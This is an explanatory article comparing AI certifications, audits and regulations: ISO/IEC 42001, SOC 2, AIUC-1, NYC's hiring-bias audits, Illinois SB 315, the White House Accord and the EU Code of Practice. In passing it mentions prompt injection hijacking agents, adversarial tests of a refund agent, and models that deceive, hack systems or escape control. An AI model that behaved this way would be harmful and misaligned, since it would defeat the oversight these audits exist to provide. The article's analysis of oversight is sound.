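ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a page by NSF, which sells certification, lists leadership, planning, risk assessment and performance evaluation among the standard's subjects. An annex adds controls for risks such as bias. The organisation records the controls it applies in a statement of applicability.

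To issue a certificate, a certifier has to find that the management system meets the standard. At the retailer's vendor, the auditor might confirm that someone assessed the risk of wrong refunds, that a manager approved the launch, and that staff look into complaints. The auditor doesn't have to measure how often refunds go wrong. The international association of accreditation bodies (IAF, 2025) calls the standard "intentionally general" in an account of a Canadian pilot, and recommends adding testable criteria for riskier uses, as food safety schemes do.

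The first audit has two stages. Auditors first review the documents that describe the system, then interview staff, observe the work and sample records to check whether the company follows its own rules. They return at least once a year, and the company needs a full new audit every three years. The vendor could replace the model behind its agent several times during those three years and keep its certificate, provided it managed each change properly.

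### Who checks the certifier

In the US, ANAB accredits certifiers, and its page *ISO/IEC 42001* sets out the requirements. In the UK, UKAS gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI, as BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported in January. A buyer can look up a certifier in either body's register or in the IAF CertSearch database, according to Sprinto's *Accreditation bodies for ISO 42001*.

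ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems. The text costs 159 Swiss francs, but *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (NABCB, 2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces many of the clauses.

Under these rules, a certifier can't advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It can't carry out their internal audits either, even under another name. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in IT or data protection and at least one year of work related to AI systems. That is reasonable preparation for judging whether a company follows its procedures, but it wouldn't qualify anyone to test a frontier model for deception.

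A client can withhold source code, raw data or other sensitive material. The certifier then has to decide whether it can still audit the system adequately, and must not go ahead if it can't.

The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and include a notice that it doesn't authorise the company to label products, processes or services. A vendor that advertises an "ISO 42001 certified agent" is therefore breaking rules that its certifier must enforce.

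Under ISO/IEC 42006, the vendor still chooses and pays its certifier, as Gujarat's factories once chose and paid their pollution auditors. The certifier in turn pays the accreditation body.

### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's signed opinion on a company's controls over its information systems, not a certificate. SOC2Auditors' *SOC 2 for AI companies* lists five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A report may cover only some of them. Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* explains that a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over three to twelve months. The opinion takes one of the four forms that financial auditors use.

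A Type 2 report is more informative than a certificate because it describes the auditor's tests and lists exceptions, which are cases where a control failed. For example, the auditor might check 25 former employees and find that two could still log in. The opinion can be unqualified despite a few exceptions like this, so a buyer should read the list as well as the opinion. The report may not cover the vendor's suppliers, including the company whose model runs the agent.

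The audit firm Linford & Co, quoted by State of AI, says auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around an AI system but not on its output. An auditor can confirm that the vendor tested its agent for bias, but doesn't judge whether the results were fair. The audit doesn't cover the model's safety at all.

The AICPA, whose members sell SOC 2 examinations, last revised the trust services criteria in 2022. It has proposed an update and is taking comments until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A second proposal concerns how a report should describe the company's system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

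### AIUC-1 and quarterly retesting

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that AICPA now pairs with SOC 2. Assessors test the agent itself before awarding the certificate. AICPA and AIUC describe their joint offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

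An outside firm carries out the audit, while AIUC does the technical testing. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, writes that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts. Schellman, another audit firm, says the standard covers six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact.

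Quarterly retesting is AIUC-1's main advantage over the other two documents, but a vendor that updates its agent weekly would still make about a dozen changes between tests.

The scope of a certificate can be narrow. In August KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to earn the certificate. KPMG's certificate covers only one product, aIQ Capture, which went through more than 900 technical tests for problems such as hallucinations and prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks an agent.

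A count of tests also doesn't show how many the agent failed. Even if an agent passed all 900 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.33% at 95% confidence, or 33 failures in 10,000 conversations. This assumes that the tests resemble real conversations.

Much of the public information about AIUC-1 comes from organisations that profit from it. When the accounting software company Fieldguide earned the certificate, Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AIUC-1 audits, praised its "rigorous technical testing" in the announcement (CPA Practice Advisor, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026).

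AIUC has several roles that could conflict. It accredits the auditors and tests the agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, which helped to develop the standard, AIUC's team also identifies gaps in a client's safeguards and works with the client to fix them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier couldn't do this for its own client, but ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't apply to AIUC-1. Although customers benefit when a vendor fixes a flaw, AIUC has an interest in concluding that its advice worked.

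| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 2 report | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessors examine | How the company manages AI | Whether its controls worked over a period | A particular agent and the controls around it |
| Who oversees them | An accreditation body such as UKAS | Accountancy regulators and the profession's own review system | AIUC |
| How often they return | At least yearly | Usually yearly | At least quarterly for technical tests |
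| What it can't show | How well the product performs | Whether the AI's output is accurate or fair | How the agent handles tasks outside the tests |

### How to read a certificate

The retailer can check each of the vendor's documents in the same order:

1. Read the scope, and look for the name of the product and of the company selling it. A certificate for the vendor's analytics software doesn't cover its refund agent.
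2. Check the dates. A SOC 2 report on January to June can't cover an agent that the vendor launched in September.
3. Ask which version of the agent the assessors examined, which model it used, and what the vendor has changed since.
4. Look for exclusions, such as a supplier, a country or the agent's power to issue refunds. For ISO/IEC 42001, ask for the statement of applicability.
5. Ask what exceptions the assessors found. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier can issue a certificate while minor faults remain, if it accepts the company's plan to fix them. Those faults will be in the audit report, which the certifier gives only to the client.
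6. Find out which tests the assessors actually ran. Reading a refund policy, sampling past refunds and trying to trick the agent into paying a fraudster are very different checks. For the last, ask how many attempts succeeded.

Desai adds that buyers should find out who did the assessment and be wary if the same firm helped design the controls. A vendor may have good reasons to keep its full report private, but can usually share it under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor refuses, the retailer should give the certificate less weight.

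Good answers to all six questions still wouldn't show how well the agent would deal with this retailer's customers and refund rules. The retailer could find out more by testing it on a few hundred mock requests, some of them dishonest, before letting it handle real money.

### The bias audits New York requires

The documents above are voluntary, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly, independent bias audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools. The city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, as CIO Dive reported. Employers must post the audit results on their websites and, according to Employsome, tell candidates about the tool 10 business days in advance.

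The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants in one group and 40 of 200 in another. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the second group's impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, which means its members are selected two-thirds as often as the first group's.

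Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants investigation. In this example, the tool would have to select 48 people from the second group to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although discrimination laws still apply.

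Small groups make the ratio unstable. If the tool selects 6 of 20 applicants in one group and 4 of 20 in the other, the ratio is again 0.67, but one more selection from the second group would raise it to 0.83. The city therefore lets auditors leave out racial or ethnic groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures but may leave the smallest minorities with no information.

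An employer can also rely on an audit that pools its data with those of other employers using the same tool. Suppose the employer in the example pools its figures with nine others of the same size, where the tool selects 30% of both groups. Across all ten employers, the tool selects 600 of 2,000 applicants from one group and 580 of 2,000 from the other. The pooled ratio is 0.97, which hides the employer's own ratio of 0.67. An employer that receives such an audit from a vendor should also calculate the ratio for its own applicants.

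The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, so they could expose a pattern like the one at General Motors. They don't cover age or disability, even though the first algorithmic hiring bias case settled by the EEOC, the federal employment regulator, was about age.

### How many employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking for an audit report and a notice to candidates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct mistakes.

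| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers read it. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse staff, for example. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants.

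The published results were remarkably good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Evidence from inside the industry suggests that the tools were less fair than this. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, people in the audit industry told these researchers that many tools, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

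An employer with a bad result has a financial reason to hide it. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.67 could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more than the fine. Favourable published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

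The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints.

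The 17 instances were only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole city. The difference between 17 and one is still strong evidence that the agency was missing problems. The Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the agency struggled most when employers disclosed nothing. Relying on complaints has the same weakness, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

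### What a missing audit means

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, companies largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

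Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or may never have heard of the law. It may also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result, or keeping the report on an obscure page. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another used these tools elsewhere but refrained from using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools altogether.

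The 18 published audits don't establish a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The rate would be 90% if the law covered 20 employers, including those 18, but only 10% if it covered 180.

The city could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring larger employers to declare which hiring tools they use and explain any exemptions they claim. A false declaration would be easier to investigate than a missing web page, and job seekers would learn about unaudited tools.

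## Outside audits required by law or pledged to governments

New York City struggled to enforce its hiring audits partly because outsiders couldn't tell which employers the law covered. Illinois has since passed an audit law that uses numerical thresholds to cover only the largest AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a company to hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

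Companies rarely publish their computing totals, so outsiders may still have to guess them. But from January 2027, covered developers must also register with the state, which will publish a list of those that have, so anyone can check whether a well-known developer is missing and ask why.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the audit duty in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, which mainly require disclosure. The bill had sponsors from both parties. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

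### When the Illinois duties begin

Law firms disagree about when Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill. Levi and colleagues give July 6, 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that he signed on a Monday. Nothing depends on the difference, since the Act fixes its own start dates:

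| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Registration, transparency reports on new models, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| January 1, 2028 | The duty to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it; yearly audits |
| January 1, 2029 | The state's yearly report on incidents |

A company that later grows large enough for the law to cover it has 90 days before its audit duty starts. If its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer on January 1, 2029, and the duty starts on April 1.

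MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law requires. The public may wait longer for results, because the Act requires developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028 but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

### What the auditor has to judge

The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, publish a transparency report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit report, signed by the lead auditor, must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including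 whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

These audits mostly check whether a company followed its own rules. An auditor could find that a developer ran every test in its framework but never assess whether the tests were good.

The ban on misleading statements could take the audit beyond a check of dates and signatures and make it much more like an audit of a safety claim. Suppose a developer announces that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, but the auditor finds an internal test in which the model did. The developer may have broken the law even if it followed every step of its framework. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor would have to examine the test and the company's reasons for discounting it.

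A developer also can't leave internal deployments out of the audit altogether, as the company in the earlier example did, because the developer's framework has to cover risks from internal use. The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections of the Act, so the auditor needs to check them only where the framework also covers them.

The Illinois law covers only catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage because a model helped with weapons, committed crimes without human oversight, or escaped control. An audit under the law therefore won't cover biased hiring or a chatbot that encourages suicide.

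### Who may audit, and what they can see

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by subcontracting the technical work, and a specialist evaluator could qualify if it learned to audit. The Act requires no licence or exam. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but as Brundage and colleagues acknowledged, no criteria for auditing frontier AI are both generally accepted and detailed enough to use, so the first auditors will largely have to choose their own.

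The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. This rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, because the Illinois General Assembly didn't define "financial interest". Accenture reportedly uses Claude and helps other companies deploy it. A narrow reading would allow an audit firm to earn far more from selling a developer's products than from auditing the developer. The auditor must at least disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in the report.

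The Act gives auditors stronger access rights than any of the voluntary arrangements. The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. A company that refuses breaks the law, whereas OpenAI can decline a request from Transluce. But "materials" most naturally means documents. The Act doesn't mention interviews or permission to run the model, so an auditor who wants either will have to argue that the work is impossible without it.

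The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These measures protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to defend an unwelcome finding six months later. The engagement contract should let the auditor keep a secure record of the evidence behind each conclusion, even if that record never leaves the developer's premises.

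Staff may also be able to talk to the auditor more safely than OpenAI's employees could talk to METR. The Act's list of people to whom safety staff can report leaves out auditors, but the Act also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to protect employees who disclose a violation in good faith, without limiting whom they tell. An employee who told the auditor that a required test never took place could probably rely on this protection, though one who described a danger that broke no rule might have a weaker case.

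### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The redaction rules are much like California's, and they don't allow a developer to redact a finding merely because it is embarrassing.

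The developer writes the summary, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to confirm that it is fair. The Act also doesn't give the auditor the right to tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions, a right that Apollo Research and Transluce secured at OpenAI. An auditor can still ask for both in its contract.

It is also uncertain how much of the report state officials will see. They can ask the developer for it, but the Act lets the developer redact their copy too. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. If officials can't get an unredacted report, the Attorney General will have to decide whether to act on one from which the company has removed evidence.

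The emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information, but only the Attorney General can sue for the larger penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to developers that fail to have an audit, make misleading statements or break their own frameworks. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved in fees, though the bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine. There is no penalty for a poor audit result itself, but the Attorney General can use it as evidence of violations that carry penalties.

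### Proposals to regulate the auditors

Illinois lets the developer decide who is competent to audit. Other proposals would give the state some say in that decision. CDT describes one popular approach, the independent verification organisation, which certifies AI models against specific claims or requirements.

California's SB 813 concerns standards for such organisations. An early version, from 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could then have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given them a strong reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier, much as Gujarat's factories shopped around when the rewards were far smaller.

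California's AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. Under its 2025 text, auditors would have to enrol before carrying out any AI audit required by state law, and the public could report misconduct by enrolled auditors. A register makes it easier to find out who an auditor is and whether others have complained, but it doesn't show that the auditor is competent unless the state also tests for that. Legislators amended both Californian bills after introducing them, so anyone relying on either can check its current text and status on the legislature's site.

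Virginia's HB 797 involves a study. This approach is slower, but it has some merit because nobody has yet shown that certifying a frontier model works.

### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the US has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should establish:

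1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the response.

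This structure is sensible, and banks and listed companies use a similar one. The third layer may be broader than an Illinois audit, because controls can fail even when a company follows its framework perfectly.

But the Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, aren't among the six signatories. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that the task force following up on the Accord has no statutory authority.

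The Accord originally had no deadlines. The task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
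| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Under this schedule, each company will hire its auditor up to a month before it has standards for the auditor to check it against. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees may therefore meet before any auditor has reported, and a company could meet every deadline without having been audited.

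Four weeks is also very little time to choose an auditor carefully. Some companies may not have to choose one, because the Accord also accepts an "evaluator". OpenAI already presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments, but that claim is overstated, because a study of one training run can't establish whether a company's controls work as a whole.

### The missing definition of an auditor

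Desai mainly objects that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could fulfil the promise by giving specialists six months inside the company, and another by paying a consultancy to read its policies for a week. Desai also worries that an evaluator might agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks.

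Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if the companies adopted her remedy, which includes minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and accreditation where appropriate. Her criticism of the Accord still holds, because anyone can see that the definitions are missing. Her remedy deserves more caution, because requirements modelled on accountancy could exclude small groups like METR that know the most about the models. The Illinois test of competence is a better starting point because it can admit both firms like Schellman and groups like METR.

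Until somebody defines the terms, readers can ask each company to publish its auditor's name, the scope of the work and the standard the auditor will apply. A company that has hired an independent auditor by December 31 should be able to publish these details in January.

Illinois could eventually let a federal scheme replace its own audits. The Act allows developers to comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if that document requires incident reports and independent audits at least roughly as demanding as the state's. The Accord seems unlikely to qualify because it has no legal force and does not define an audit.

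### Early access for the US government

The government can also test models itself. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists protecting government and private computer systems against attack and reducing burdensome regulation among the order's aims.

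The order calls for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft called for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 working days, slightly more than the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most serious risks. It is far more than the three or four days that the UK's AI Security Institute had with some models. If developers grant the full period, government testers will have time to design new tests as well as run existing ones.

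Developers can refuse or offer less time, though. The public also learns little from the arrangement because the framework for the reviews was still confidential when ARI asked for its release in September.

### External evaluation in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. (Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.)

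The Code lets a developer skip the external tests in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked for qualified evaluators early but couldn't appoint any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

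The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could abuse it. Good evaluators may turn down a developer that offers three days of access and demands control over publication, and the developer can then report that it found nobody. Officials at the EU's AI Office, who receive the developer's explanation, should ask to see the terms it offered.

Under the Code, evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. How to judge their qualifications and independence in practice is still under discussion. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on the question and published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

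Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

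The power to appoint experts matters most for independence, because these experts don't depend on the developer for access or for their next contract. But the Commission can use this power only when documents aren't enough to determine whether a developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks, so it can't replace routine testing before release.

### The rules compared

| | Illinois, SB 315 | White House Accord | June 2026 order | EU AI Act and Code |
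|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes; audits from 2028 | No | No | The Act is; signing the Code is optional |
| What outsiders examine | Whether the company complies with the law and its own framework | Whether the company's controls work | Models before release | Models, for each systemic risk |
| Standard | Accepted auditing standards, not yet settled for AI | Each company's own, due in January 2027 | A framework that was confidential in September 2026 | The Code's rules on evaluation |
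| Who qualifies | A competent auditor with access to technical experts and no financial interest in the developer | Undefined | Government testers | Evaluators with relevant expertise, experience and security |
| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | At most a summary of the developer's report |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; limits on sale |

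No single regime covers everything. Illinois has the best publication rules, but its audits mainly check compliance. The EU's approach includes model testing and serious penalties, but most of the results stay with officials. A developer that sells in both places will need an auditor for Illinois and evaluators for the EU. It could save money by letting the auditor rely on the evaluators' tests, provided the auditor checks that they were run on the released model.

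### The case for requiring audits

A voluntary evaluation lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. A company has the most reason to end it when it is about to release a risky model or has something to hide, which is also when the public most needs the evaluation to continue. A legal duty removes this choice. It also applies to competitors that would never have volunteered, so being evaluated no longer puts a careful company at a disadvantage.

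Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a wider move from disclosure to verification. Under SB 315, a regulator who suspects that a company isn't following its framework starts with a signed report by someone who has seen the unredacted records, rather than having to investigate from scratch as under disclosure laws. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, presents it as a way to put safeguards in place before a catastrophe, in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

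In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by companies or assessors they selected. This is overstated, because Gray Swan and others test public models without an invitation. But Illinois law doesn't solve the problem, because developers will still select their auditors. The federation's proposed clearinghouse would handle accreditation and funding, and could solve the problem if the law also required developers to admit the auditors the clearinghouse chose.

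### The fear of a paper exercise

Critics worry that audits will produce reports without making anything safer. CDT cites New York City's hiring law as a mandate that appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) questions how anyone can ensure that the evaluations companies have promised to allow will produce useful results.

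In Illinois, the danger comes mainly from the frameworks, because auditors check each developer against its own. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for biological risk at least 20 days before release, with outside virologists and a fixed threshold, while a second promises "appropriate testing". If the first tests one model 15 days before release, its auditor reports a deviation. If the second runs a single automated quiz the night before each launch, its auditor reports none. A customer who compared the two audits would trust the less careful developer, and the first developer would have good reason to make its next framework vaguer.

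Because the Act requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, an auditor could report that a commitment to "appropriate testing" gives staff no way to know when they have failed to meet it. Officials can also compare frameworks and publicly name the vague ones, though the Act gives them no power to set the thresholds.

CDT warns that outside assessment may miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. SB 315 handles the first problem fairly well, since it covers internal use and models that evade control. It handles the second badly, because most people are far more likely to encounter a biased or manipulative system than a catastrophe. On the third, a clean audit gives an Illinois developer no legal immunity, whereas a certificate under the early version of SB 813 would have. The audit may still impress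 a jury or a customer who doesn't read its scope.

A law that required auditors to certify models as safe would avoid the problem of vague frameworks but run into a harder one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously difficult to build, and that experts don't agree on which risks matter most. Auditors can establish today whether a company ran the tests it promised, but nobody can yet certify with the same confidence that a frontier model won't cause a disaster. A law that demanded such a certificate would mostly reward auditors willing to sign without that confidence.
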